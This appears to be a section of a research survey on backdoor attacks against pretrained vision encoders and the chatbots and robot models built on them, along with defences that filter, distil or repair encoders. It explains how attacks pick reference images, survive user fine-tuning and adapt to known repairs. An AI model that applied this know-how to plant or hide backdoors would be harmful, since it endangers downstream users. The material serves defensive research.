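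An attack can succeed without meeting the condition, because the condition assumes that the whole difference between the vectors counts against the target class. A difference in a random direction in 512 dimensions would typically change a given lead by about 4% of the maximum, or 0.14 at c = 0.8. The real difference is unlikely to be random. It probably comes from cat features that the encoder still represents in the triggered image, and a probe that separates animals from vehicles responds to those features.

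Measurements by Tao and colleagues suggest that the attack usually works even when triggered images cluster less tightly than the guarantee requires. On an encoder trained on ImageNet, images triggered by BadEncoder had an average similarity to each other of 0.87 to 0.93. Their average similarity to any single vector can then be at most about 0.93 to 0.96, which is too low for a guarantee with the probe in the example. The attack still succeeded about 99% of the time on all three downstream tasks, although the classifiers had two hidden layers and were not linear probes.

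Real probes often use feature vectors of unequal length, and then cosine similarity alone cannot guarantee that the probe will choose the target class. Suppose the target class leads by 1 on the reference image, with the features contributing −1 and the biases +2. If a triggered image's vector points in the same direction but is three times as long, the lead becomes −3 + 2 = −1, so the target class loses. For vectors of lengths a and b with cosine similarity c, the distance in the condition becomes √(a² + b² − 2abc). This matters for BadEncoder because its loss doesn't control vector length, and Tao and colleagues found unusually large values in its triggered vectors.

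A zero-shot classifier avoids this problem because it compares only the directions of vectors. The condition applies to it directly, with the sentence vectors as weights and no biases. If the vectors for "A photo of a truck" and "A photo of a car" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart. If the reference image of a truck scores 0.06 higher for the truck sentence than for the car sentence, the condition guarantees the result only if c exceeds 0.9955.

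### Choosing a reference image

The margin is positive only if the user's classifier classifies the reference image correctly, and the attacker cannot check this. Jia and colleagues collected three pictures of trucks from the web and ran their attack with each, using an encoder trained on CIFAR10, with STL10 as the downstream task.

| Reference image | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
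|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The classifier recognised the first truck and misclassified the other two. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues assumed a reference image that the classifier labels correctly, so the success rates near 99% apply to an attacker who has already chosen such an image.

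The result for Truck 2 is far below the 10.38% that a clean encoder gives. STL10 has 8,000 test images, 800 of which show trucks, but with the trigger added, the classifier labeled only about 18 images "truck". The trigger evidently made it mislabel nearly all the real trucks. The backdoor worked in feature space, but it moved images into the wrong class.

Jia and colleagues conclude from the last row that the attack works once the classifier recognises at least one of the reference images, but a single set of three is weak evidence for this. With several references, the loss is lower when triggered images are similar to all of them on average, which favours a direction somewhere between them. Averaging three trucks may cancel the peculiarities that caused the two errors and keep what trucks have in common. If so, three references that fail individually might work together, and one good reference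 might not be enough in a set with many bad ones. Repeating the test with other combinations would distinguish the two explanations.

Tao and colleagues tested more systematically how the choice of reference images affects DRUPE, which moves each triggered image towards the nearest of several references. On a traffic sign task, the attack succeeded 99.16% of the time with three typical pictures of the target class and 68.23% with three atypical ones. Visually simple pictures (96.51%) and complex ones (97.10%) worked about equally well. Increasing the number of references from two to ten raised the success rate slightly, from 95.96% to 98.96%. An attacker who can't test the user's classifier would therefore do better to collect several typical pictures, which are easy to find for trucks but may be harder to find for a rare disease.

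### When the user also trains the encoder

The results so far assume a fixed encoder, but Tao and colleagues also tested DRUPE against a user who trains the whole network on STL10. The attack success rate fell from 96.72% to 48.55%, while clean accuracy rose from 74.43% to 76.18%. A good part of the backdoor survived. They compare this setting to training a new model from scratch, but such a model would have no backdoor and would assign only about 10% of images to the target class.

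The condition for linear probes illustrates how fragile the guarantee is. In the example with c = 0.99, the vectors are 0.141 apart and the limit is 0.2. If fine-tuning moves each vector 0.03 directly away from the other, their distance exceeds the limit and the guarantee no longer holds, even if the classifier's weights and margin stay the same. However, the user's images contain no triggers, so fine-tuning does not specifically train the encoder to separate the two vectors.

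Tao and colleagues think few users will train the whole network, because encoders have become so large. Jin and colleagues disagree, saying that full fine-tuning is still common for vision encoders of moderate size and in specialised fields. Full fine-tuning defeats many older attacks. Jin and colleagues note that the success rate of the latent backdoor, the 2019 attack on "teacher" classifiers, dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer. BadEncoder also mostly failed after full fine-tuning in tests by Wang and colleagues, who designed TransTroj to survive it.

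Jin and colleagues compared their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, with two others whose backdoors stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. FAB, originally a language-model attack, simulates the user's fine-tuning during the attack. Hibernated Backdoor tries to make the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning also activate the backdoor. The table gives flip rates after full fine-tuning. For the aerial photographs, the attacker prepared the backdoor on the RESISC collection and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, with "parking lot" as the target in both.

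| Attack | Tissue images, ResNet-50 | Aerial, ResNet-50 | Aerial, CLIP | Aerial, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | 1.89% | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.87% |
| FAB | 58.34% | 17.93% | 0.27% | 5.29% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 63.26% | 12.33% | 0.02% | 3.38% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 71.81% | 87.46% | 48.91% | 39.74% |

On tissue images, which have only two classes, FAB and Hibernated Backdoor come close to Poison-then-Hide, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Their results differ clearly on the aerial photographs. Jin and colleagues suspect that CLIP is harder to attack than the ResNet because ordinary fine-tuning changes CLIP's features more. They used a CLIP model already fine-tuned on labelled ImageNet images, so their CLIP figure may not apply exactly to the encoder OpenAI released.

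The attacker also has to design the trigger with the user's fine-tuning in mind. Random noise, a wave pattern and the latent backdoor's trigger all worked to some extent before fine-tuning but had little effect afterwards. The optimised trigger survived, but it took about five simulated fine-tuned models to make it reliable. With only one, the attack was brittle. The attack can also fail if the user's own data includes most of the images the attacker poisoned, correctly labelled.

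An attacker can instead put the backdoor where fine-tuning changes little. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision encoder, the layer that connects it to the language model, and the language model itself changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position. Their attack, INFUSE, trains only these stable parts, using demonstrations in which an object such as a blue mug is the trigger.

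After users had fine-tuned on clean data, INFUSE's success rate was 95.3% in one set of simulations and 79.8% on a real robot arm, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack, BadVLA. Success mostly means that the robot fails at its task when the trigger object is present. The experiment shows that fine-tuning a whole model can leave the encoder almost unchanged. But the backdoor is spread over the language model as well as the encoder, so the encoder alone might not have been enough.

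Parameter-efficient methods are designed to change even less. LoRA, for example, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Jin and colleagues used LoRA to adapt a ResNet-18 to house numbers, updating 2.54% of the parameters. The attack success rate was 54.98%, and clean accuracy was 96.21%. This was a single run with one configuration, so it is weak evidence of how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning.

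*BadBone* targets users who leave the model unchanged and learn only a prompt, here a border of pixels added to every image. The attack alternates between learning a border, as the user will later do, and training the backdoor into the model. The backdoor is meant to work only when an image has both a learned border and the trigger, so someone who tests the model without a border is unlikely to notice it. The attack's success rate was 98.66% with a ResNet-50 and CIFAR10, and it also worked when the user's form of prompt differed from the attacker's.

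### Several targets in one encoder

A single encoder can contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger. BadEncoder's loss allows this by averaging over all pairs of task and target class. Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks at once through an encoder trained on CIFAR10, using as triggers a white square in the bottom right corner, a green one in the top left and a purple one in the centre.

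| Task | Success rate, attacked alone | Success rate, attacked together | Clean accuracy, clean → backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.64% | 93.35% | 81.84% → 82.98% |
| SVHN | 99.14% | 100.00% | 58.50% → 69.74% |
| STL10 | 99.73% | 100.00% | 76.14% → 75.75% |

Only traffic signs showed a loss, of about five points. Three STL10 classes worked about equally well, with success rates of 99.73% for "airplane", 99.86% for "horse" and 100% for "truck". Clean accuracy fell by half a point.

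The squares differed in colour and position, which makes them easy to tell apart. Jia and colleagues did not test similar triggers or large numbers of them, so it is unclear how many targets one encoder can be backdoored for before the backdoors interfere with each other.

Poisoned training data can also plant several backdoors in one encoder. In CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues gave each of three classes its own trigger, and in another test did the same for three tasks. They report that the attack remained successful in both cases. However, a poisoner needs poisoned images for every target and has to fit them all into the share of the dataset they can poison. An attacker who fine-tunes an encoder can reuse the same shadow images for every trigger.

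### Tasks the attacker did not plan for

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the user's data. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL put the trigger on pictures of the target class, so the pre-training data must include such pictures, but the attacker can add them. The downstream dataset therefore does not have to be the same as the pre-training dataset, although Tao and colleagues write that it does. Zhang and colleagues added target-class pictures to test both attacks on classes that the rest of the pre-training data lacked. The attacks did poorly, but they had also done poorly when the two datasets matched.

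CorruptEncoder uses three pictures of the target class, and BadEncoder uses one that the classifier recognises. Neither needs the user's data to resemble the pre-training data. Poison-then-Hide needs a small labelled dataset for a task like the user's.

The attacker's dataset has to be similar enough to the user's. The backdoor that Jin and colleagues prepared with house numbers had almost no effect when the user fine-tuned on MNIST's handwritten digits. This fine-tuning may not have erased the backdoor, because the trigger apparently does little on handwritten digits even in a model where the backdoor is active. When the user fine-tuned on house numbers and only the test images came from MNIST, the flip rate was still just 1.07%.

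Sometimes the user's task doesn't include the target class. Suppose the reference image is a stop sign and the user classifies birds by species. The encoder still maps triggered bird images to nearly the same vector as the stop sign, so the classifier should label them all as whichever species it would assign to the stop sign, perhaps one with red feathers. If the stop sign's vector is close to a boundary between species, the labels may be split between two or three species. The attacker can't choose the outcome, but the user's classifier still fails on triggered images.

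Jia and colleagues ran their encoders on tasks they had not targeted, but measured only clean accuracy there. Truck 2 comes closest to a test, since the classifier did not recognize it as a truck and the trigger caused even real trucks to be misclassified. Counting the most common prediction for triggered images on an untargeted task would settle the question with little extra work. Users of zero-shot classifiers have a further reason to care, because they can add a class at any time by writing a sentence, and doing so may make a previously unsuccessful backdoor work.

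An attacker who only wants to cause errors does not need to know the downstream task. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes an attack on audio models that works without this knowledge. The trigger reduced performance on every task in a standard speech benchmark, and speech and phoneme recognition fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Performance on sounds without the trigger was almost unchanged.

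### Image search and segmentation

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Platonic Defense* that a single set of encoder weights now often serves classification, segmentation and other tasks. Whether a backdoor carries over to a given task depends on which part of the encoder's output the application uses.

Image search should inherit the backdoor most directly. A search engine that ranks pictures by how similar their feature vectors are to the query's doesn't need a classifier to recognise the reference image. If a triggered query has a similarity of 0.99 to the reference image, every picture in the database scores within 0.141 of what it would score if the reference image were the query. A search with a triggered photo of a cat would therefore return roughly the same results as a search with the truck image. Someone who uploads triggered pictures to the database could also make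 them appear in searches for trucks.

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is harder to attack. It uses the encoder's local features, one vector for each small region, whereas BadEncoder's loss controls only the summary vector for the whole image. In many networks the summary is an average, so two images can have the same summary but different local features, just as the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four 1s. Even if an attacker matched every local feature to the reference image, the segmentation would show the reference truck's outline where the truck stood in that image, instead of labelling the cat's pixels "truck".

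The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists pixel-by-pixel classification and the influence of surrounding context as the special difficulties of segmentation, and notes that an early attack on particular objects had low success rates. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) presents what it describes as the first backdoor framework for large video segmentation models, tested mainly on two fairly small datasets. These attacks target models built for segmentation, so they don't show that a backdoor planted in a general encoder for another purpose also works in a segmentation system built on that encoder.

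Experiments with adversarial perturbations give indirect evidence. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) leaves the encoder unchanged and alters images so that their features move away from normal. The altered images misled classification, segmentation and image search, whereas perturbations made for one task transferred poorly to others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) used a similar method on DINOv2 and found it less effective against depth estimation than an attack designed for that task. Its explanation is that depth depends on spatial relations among pixels, which are lost in a single summary vector. Damaged features evidently harm many applications, but neither paper tries to steer all of them towards one chosen answer.

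### Chatbots that share an encoder

The inheritance argument applies well to chatbots that accept images, because their developers often keep the encoder frozen. BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack on such chatbots, targets a picture rather than a class, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a list of labels. For the attack to work, the language model only has to describe the chosen picture correctly, as it normally would.

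A backdoored encoder affects more than captioning. Liu and Zhang ran LLaVA with one on eight benchmarks, which tested captioning, answering questions about images, and whether the model reports objects that aren't there. With the trigger, performance fell by an average of 77.6% relative to normal. LLaVA got about 35% right on two sets of questions, but over a third of those questions had only two possible answers. It got 54% of these right, which is close to guessing, and 14.73% of the open-ended questions. Without the trigger, the backdoored encoder lowered LLaVA's scores by an average of 1.4 points.

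The backdoor also worked without extra effort when Liu and Zhang put the same encoder into the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, where the attack success rate was again 100%. They compared their attack, BadVision, with ImgTroj, which trains the backdoor into the connecting layer and the language model. ImgTroj succeeded 86.3% of the time on the smaller LLaVA and had to be repeated for the larger one, where it succeeded 65.7% of the time. BadVision took eight hours to prepare and ImgTroj an hour and a half, so BadVision is worth the extra time mainly when several chatbots use the same encoder.

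High similarity between triggered images and the chosen target picture does not guarantee success here either. The figures below are for CLIP with LLaVA.

| Attack | Average similarity to the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.28–0.30 | not measured |
| Faint pattern, clean encoder | 0.52–0.63 | 10–53% |
| BadEncoder | 0.58–0.59 | 0–4% |
| BadVision | 0.85–0.86 | 100% |

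BadEncoder brought images at least as close to the target as the faint pattern did on most datasets, but it almost never produced the right caption. In one example, LLaVA described a triggered photo as a large dark area with a little light in the background. The language model may fail to interpret a feature vector that is fairly similar to the target, particularly when the attack has damaged the encoder's normal function. But with EVA and MiniGPT-4, similarities of about 0.76 were enough for BadVision to succeed almost every time.

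Liu and Zhang doubt that poisoned captions could achieve the same control. When they tried Carlini and Terzis's method on two CLIP encoders, the average similarity between triggered images and the target picture rose only from 0.120 to 0.126 on one and from 0.232 to 0.265 on the other. A caption such as "a cat on a carpet" leaves out most of what is in a particular photograph, so training on it can't determine those details. This is a fair explanation, but the figures only measure similarity to one exact picture. They don't rule out that a poisoned encoder might still make a chatbot mention a cat.

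An image can activate a backdoor in a chatbot even if the chatbot's vision encoder is clean. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes a chatbot that combines a frozen, unmodified encoder with a language model that already has a backdoor triggered by text. The chatbot maps text and images into the same hidden space, so the attacker can work backwards through the encoder to find an image whose vectors match those of the trigger text. A developer who checks only the encoder would find nothing wrong.

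## Removing the backdoor from the training data or the encoder

Cleaning an encoder or its training images protects every classifier later built on that encoder. Many cleaning methods already existed for classifiers trained with labels, but most work poorly on contrastive encoders. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) investigated why.

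### Why methods for labelled data do not carry over

Li and colleagues, largely the same team that developed CTRL, described attacks on training with and without labels in one framework, which they call TRL. In this framework, an attacker poisons a dataset by choosing some images and applying a trigger to them. The trigger can be a fixed patch, a transformation such as CTRL's ripple, or a pattern that a network generates for each image. In the main comparison, they added the ripple to images of the target class, 1% of the dataset. They then trained one network with labels and others with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, using the same poison for each, so any difference came from the training.

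When the network was trained with labels, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, because the network can predict the label from the trigger alone. The two losses fell at a similar pace in training without labels. There, the encoder has to learn both the trigger and the picture's content, since only the content places a poisoned image near the target class.

The poisoned images also end up in different places. Li and colleagues measured this with an entanglement ratio,

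$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\#\{x'\in N_k(x):x'\text{ belongs to group }c\}\big]$$

where x is a clean image of the target class, N_k(x) is the set of its k nearest neighbours in feature space, and the poisoned images count as a group of their own. With MoCo on CIFAR100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly as many as were clean images of the target class. With labels, the poisoned share was no higher than the share from any unrelated class.

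These differences explain why the older defences fail:

- **Anti-Backdoor Learning** sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest. When it set aside 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images with labels and 2.4% without.
- **Activation clustering** looks for a class that splits into two groups. It rated the target class as less suspicious than some of the others.
- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. With labels, removing about 240 neurons ended the attack. Without labels, accuracy and attack success fell together until almost no neurons were left.

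Labels make less difference for some other combinations of trigger and detector. When the trigger was a patch, the detector SCAn caught 76.7% of poisoned images without labels and 85.5% with them, both at a 2% false alarm rate. Neural Cleanse missed the ripple trigger in both cases, with anomaly scores of 0.72 and 1.47 against a threshold of 2, so its failure is due as much to the trigger as to the lack of labels.

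Using the encoder for a different task did not remove the backdoor either. When Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR100 and a classifier for CIFAR10 on top of it, the trigger cut accuracy from 53.3% to 18.1%. The classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class. This is direct evidence that a backdoor can concentrate errors in one class even when the user's task does not include the attacker's target class.

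### Searching the training images for a patch

PatchSearch, which Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, removes poisoned images before the final encoder is trained. It needs no labels or trusted images, but the defender has to train a preliminary encoder on the poisoned data first. The defender then

1. sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their feature vectors,
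2. uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a network's output, to find the 60 × 60 pixel patch that best explains why an image is in its cluster,
3. pastes this patch on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the same cluster, which gives the image's poison score,
4. scores two images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until none are left,
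5. trains a small classifier to recognise the 20 most suspicious patches, and deletes every image it flags.

Pasting a trigger on a picture of a car moves it to the dog cluster, while pasting a patch of dog fur rarely does. The search scores only about 6% of the dataset. In three tests, 96.5% to 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. The final classifier found 98% to 99% of all poisoned images, but 40% to 52% of the images it deleted were clean.

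The table shows the average number of false positives on triggered images under the SSL-Backdoor attack. The last column shows the results with the addition of i-CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another during training.

| Training method and poisoning rate | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder | After PatchSearch | PatchSearch and i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, 0.5% | 27 | 1,709 | 40 | 19 |
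| MoCo v3, 1% | 27 | 2,536 | 76 | 41 |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 35 | 703 | 37 | 29 |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 25 | 2,080 | 33 | 23 |

PatchSearch alone lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A surviving backdoor probably does not explain all 76 false positives in the second row. When 1% of the training data is poisoned, every training image of the target class carries the trigger, so deleting the poisoned images removes almost the whole class. The resulting encoder produced 43 false positives even on images without the trigger, compared with 19 for a clean encoder.

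By itself, i-CutMix cut the false positives in the first row to 242 and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. In a test with Rottweiler as the target, pasting in black boxes or random noise, instead of the pieces of other images that i-CutMix uses, had almost no effect. Tejankar and colleagues suggest that real pieces force the encoder to use the whole image, because any small region may belong to a different picture.

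PatchSearch depends on the trigger being a patch smaller than the object. CTRL's trigger is a ripple, so there is no single patch to cut out and test. The attack also has to work well enough for PatchSearch to detect it. With MoCo v2 the attack was too weak, so Tejankar and colleagues reused the dataset they had filtered with a MoCo v3 encoder.

*SemPurify* (2026) redraws the training images instead of deleting any. An image-tagging model describes each image, and a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion generates a new version from the description, while another network preserves the layout. The defender does not need to find the trigger, and the experiments include CLIP-style encoders. However, the defender has to regenerate every image, which would take a lot of compute for a dataset of hundreds of millions.

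### Using the density of poisoned images

Poisoned images can form an unusually dense cluster within the target class. Li and colleagues used this to filter the training data. They trained an encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR10, deleted the densest clusters of images and trained a new encoder on the rest. The results depended heavily on the smallest cluster size that the method recognises. The counts of missed images below are calculated from the detection rates they report.

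| Poisoned images | Minimum cluster size | Poisoned images missed | Clean images deleted | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 100 | about 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 2,500 | 30 | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% |

In the last case, catching 97.8% of the poisoned images still left 55, which were enough to plant a working backdoor. A clustering method found 99.6% of 500 poisoned images with no false positives, but it took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

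Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, moved the filter into the training itself. After each pass through the data, DIFT computes the density of each feature vector x,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{d_k(x)}$$

where d_k(x) is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If the k-th neighbour is 0.2 away, the density is 5, and if it is 2 away, the density is 0.5.

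Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so the defender supplies ten clean images per class as anchors. DIFT labels an image from a dense region "poisoned" only if it is far from the anchors of every class and is selected again in later passes. It then uses label spreading to give close neighbours the same label.

Deleting these images does not undo what the encoder has already learned. DIFT therefore fine-tunes the encoder on the n detected images with the loss

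$$L=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

The formula omits a tiny constant used for numerical stability. The first term spreads the poisoned vectors apart, and the second stops them from growing without limit. Ordinary training then resumes on the remaining images. Without the fine-tuning step, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR10 with SimCLR.

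Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with density filtering and retraining against CTRL, at a poisoning rate of 1% and with SimCLR.

| Dataset | No defence | Filtering and retraining | DIFT | Clean accuracy, no defence → DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% → 87.0% |
| CIFAR100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% → 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% → 45.9% |

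DIFT also did better than filtering combined with pruning, which left attack success rates between 13.1% and 35.3% on the same three datasets. Zhu and colleagues probably left images of the target class out of the CIFAR10 test, because the 2.0% attack success rate after DIFT is lower than the roughly 10% that a clean encoder gives when those images are included. They report that DIFT also works against SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder.

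Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR10 but by between 3.3 and 4.4 points on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method. The anchors could be a greater obstacle than this loss of accuracy. Ten images per class are easy to find for a benchmark, but a company that trains on unlabelled web images has no list of classes to start from.

### Copying the encoder without its backdoor

Once training is over, a defender can train a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on clean images. Saha and colleagues did this with CompRess, a form of distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). The student learns which images the teacher treats as similar. For a clean image x and a set of anchor images a₁, a₂ and so on, the teacher f′ gives the probabilities

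$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),f'(a_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),f'(a_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The student's probabilities q_i use its own vector for x and the teacher's vectors for the anchors. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i). If the teacher gives three anchors 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.20. The trigger doesn't appear in the student's training images, so Saha and colleagues expected the student not to learn the association.

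They tested the idea on MoCo v2 encoders from their own attack, with 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned.

| Clean images for distillation | Clean accuracy | False positives on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 38 |
| 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

Even the smallest clean set removed nearly all of the backdoor, but the student lost more than a third of the teacher's accuracy. In the same setting, PatchSearch kept 49.4% accuracy with 50 false positives and no clean data.

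Zhang and colleagues got better accuracy with CompRess distillation against CorruptEncoder. With a clean set 20% the size of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 89.9% to 1%, while accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 58.7%. With a 5% clean set, accuracy was 49.4%. Localized cropping stopped the same attack without any clean data and gave 56.3% accuracy, so distillation is the better choice against this attack only if the provider has a large set of trusted data.

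Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, reduced the need for clean data with a method called MIMIC. The student starts with random weights and learns from clean images amounting to 4% of the training data, or 2,000 images for CIFAR10. Its loss

- matches the student's feature vectors to the teacher's,
- adds the ordinary contrastive loss,
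- matches the regions of the image to which each layer responds most strongly.

MIMIC sets each layer's weight in the last part by estimating the mutual information between the layer's output and the final feature vector, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Han and colleagues argue that this locates the useful knowledge, most of which they find near the end of the network. Their theorem shows only that the value cannot decrease from one layer to the next, which is true of any such network. Each layer's output completely determines the final vector, so the true value should be equal at every layer. The differences they measured probably arise because mutual information is harder to estimate for earlier layers. The layer weights may still be useful in practice, since removing them made the backdoor harder to eliminate.

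MIMIC reduced BadEncoder's average attack success rate over six pairs of datasets from 97.67% to 8.14%. Plain fine-tuning on the same clean images reduced it to 17.54%, and the best of the other methods tested reduced it to 13.95%. Against SSL-Backdoor, MIMIC reduced the average from 50.68% to 9.84%. MIMIC still worked when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

In the BadEncoder tests, the reported average accuracy rose from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because of gains of about seven points on SVHN. On the other four pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points. Han and colleagues also report results for MIMIC on clean encoders, which matter because a defender may not know whether an encoder has a backdoor. All three accuracies match those for the backdoored encoders to a hundredth of a point. One set may have been copied by mistake, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders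 is uncertain.

MIMIC's results also suggest that a student can inherit a trigger it never sees. When Han and colleagues used only the first two parts of the loss, the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time. Ordinary photos sometimes have a bright corner that resembles BadEncoder's white square, so the student may learn some of the teacher's response to the trigger from clean images. The random coloured squares in SSL-Backdoor are less likely to resemble anything in a photo. Distilling the same encoder with several different triggers would test this explanation.

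### Repairing the encoder directly

Pruning needs even less data than distillation. Li and colleagues tried a method that estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, and removes the channel if this bound exceeds

$$\mu+u\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the bounds in that layer. With u = 2.4, the success rate of a CTRL-style attack on CIFAR10 fell to 14.3%, and accuracy was 80.4%. But u only worked between 2.2 and 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a classifier trained with labels. The defender needs labelled images to choose it, although the pruning itself uses no data.

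Recent defenses for CLIP search the encoder for a backdoor and then train the model to remove it. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attack's target, reconstructs a trigger, and fine-tunes the model to erase the trigger's effect. The defender needs neither the poisoned dataset nor prior knowledge of the target. However, if the method identifies the wrong target, it removes the wrong association.

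Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, avoid having to identify the target. For each clean image x, GARD searches for a faint change δ to the whole picture that moves the feature vector as far as possible,

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(f'(x+\delta),f'(x))\big]$$

where ε limits the change to each pixel. It also searches for a square patch with the same effect. GARD then fine-tunes the encoder to give both altered images the vector of the original, while CLIP's usual loss keeps images aligned with their captions.

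This works because a backdoored encoder is unusually sensitive in the direction of its backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested the two searches on BadVision, which spreads a faint trigger over the whole image, and on BadCLIP, which optimises a small patch to match the target in both images and text. Both attacks used "mushroom" as the target.

| Attack | Rise in target probability, whole-image search | Rise in target probability, patch search |
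|---|---|---|
| BadVision | 30.61 points | 0.03 points |
| BadCLIP | 0.11 points | 3.43 points |

Neither search used the target class, "mushroom", but the matching search raised it more than any of the other 999 classes. The patch did not have to resemble BadCLIP's trigger to do this. It covered four times the area and was in the centre of the image instead of a corner.

GARD reduced the success rate of six attacks, including BadEncoder, to below 1% on two versions of CLIP. It used 20,000 ImageNet images, InverTune used 50,000, and CleanCLIP, an older method based on clean fine-tuning, used 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M. Wang and colleagues describe GARD's clean accuracy as competitive, but they measured it on ImageNet, which favours methods fine-tuned on ImageNet images over those fine-tuned on CC3M. Accuracy on other tasks would be a fairer comparison.

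A user can also leave the encoder unchanged and repair its output. *The Platonic Defense*, by Chen and colleagues, assumes that large encoders represent the same image in compatible ways. The method adds noise to the suspect encoder's vectors for clean images and trains a network to recover the originals with help from the vectors of trusted encoders such as DINOv2. During use, the network moves a triggered image's vector back towards one that is consistent with the trusted encoders' vectors. This requires no labels or poisoned samples. But someone who has a trusted encoder could often use it instead, so the repair is mainly worthwhile if the suspect encoder does better on the task.

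### Choosing a method

| Method | Who can apply it | Clean data needed | Loss of clean accuracy | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Whoever trains the encoder | None | Up to 0.6 points | SSL-Backdoor |
| DIFT | Whoever trains the encoder | Ten images per class | 0.2 to 4.4 points | CTRL, SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder |
| CompRess | Anyone with the encoder | 5% to 25% of the training set's size | 2.5 to 18 points | SSL-Backdoor, CorruptEncoder |
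| MIMIC | Anyone with the encoder | 4% of the training set's size | About 3 points against BadEncoder, leaving out SVHN | BadEncoder, SSL-Backdoor |
| GARD | Anyone with the full CLIP model | 20,000 images with text | Small, according to its inventors | BadEncoder, BadVision, BadCLIP and three others |

A provider who trains on scraped images can use any method that suits the model, and can combine several. PatchSearch reduces accuracy only slightly if the trigger is a patch, and DIFT also handles the ripple trigger. Someone who downloads an encoder has no training images to filter, so only the last three methods are available. For CLIP, GARD has been tested most widely and needs relatively little data. For an encoder without a text model, MIMIC is the more practical choice, though it was tested only on small ResNet-18 encoders.

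None of the last three methods was tested on DRUPE or on Poison-then-Hide, whose backdoor is designed to return when a user fine-tunes the model. An attacker who knows the repair method can run it on their own copy before release and adjust the backdoor until it survives. Han and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, which made clean and triggered features harder to tell apart by mutual information. Hiding the difference also weakened the backdoor, so the attack succeeded only 33.29% of the time before the repair, and 11.88% afterwards. An attack that simulates the whole distillation, as BLTO simulates its victim's training, would be a harder test.

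## Detecting the backdoor from the downstream user's side

Someone who downloads an encoder cannot search its training data for poison. Someone who uses one through an online service can't do that either, and can't repair the weights because the service returns only feature vectors. Both can still test the classifier they have built and check each incoming image, and a user who has the weights can also scan the encoder.

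### Early tests on the finished classifier

In 2021, Jia and colleagues tested three defences against BadEncoder on classifiers built on a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR10. All three came from research on classifiers trained with labels.

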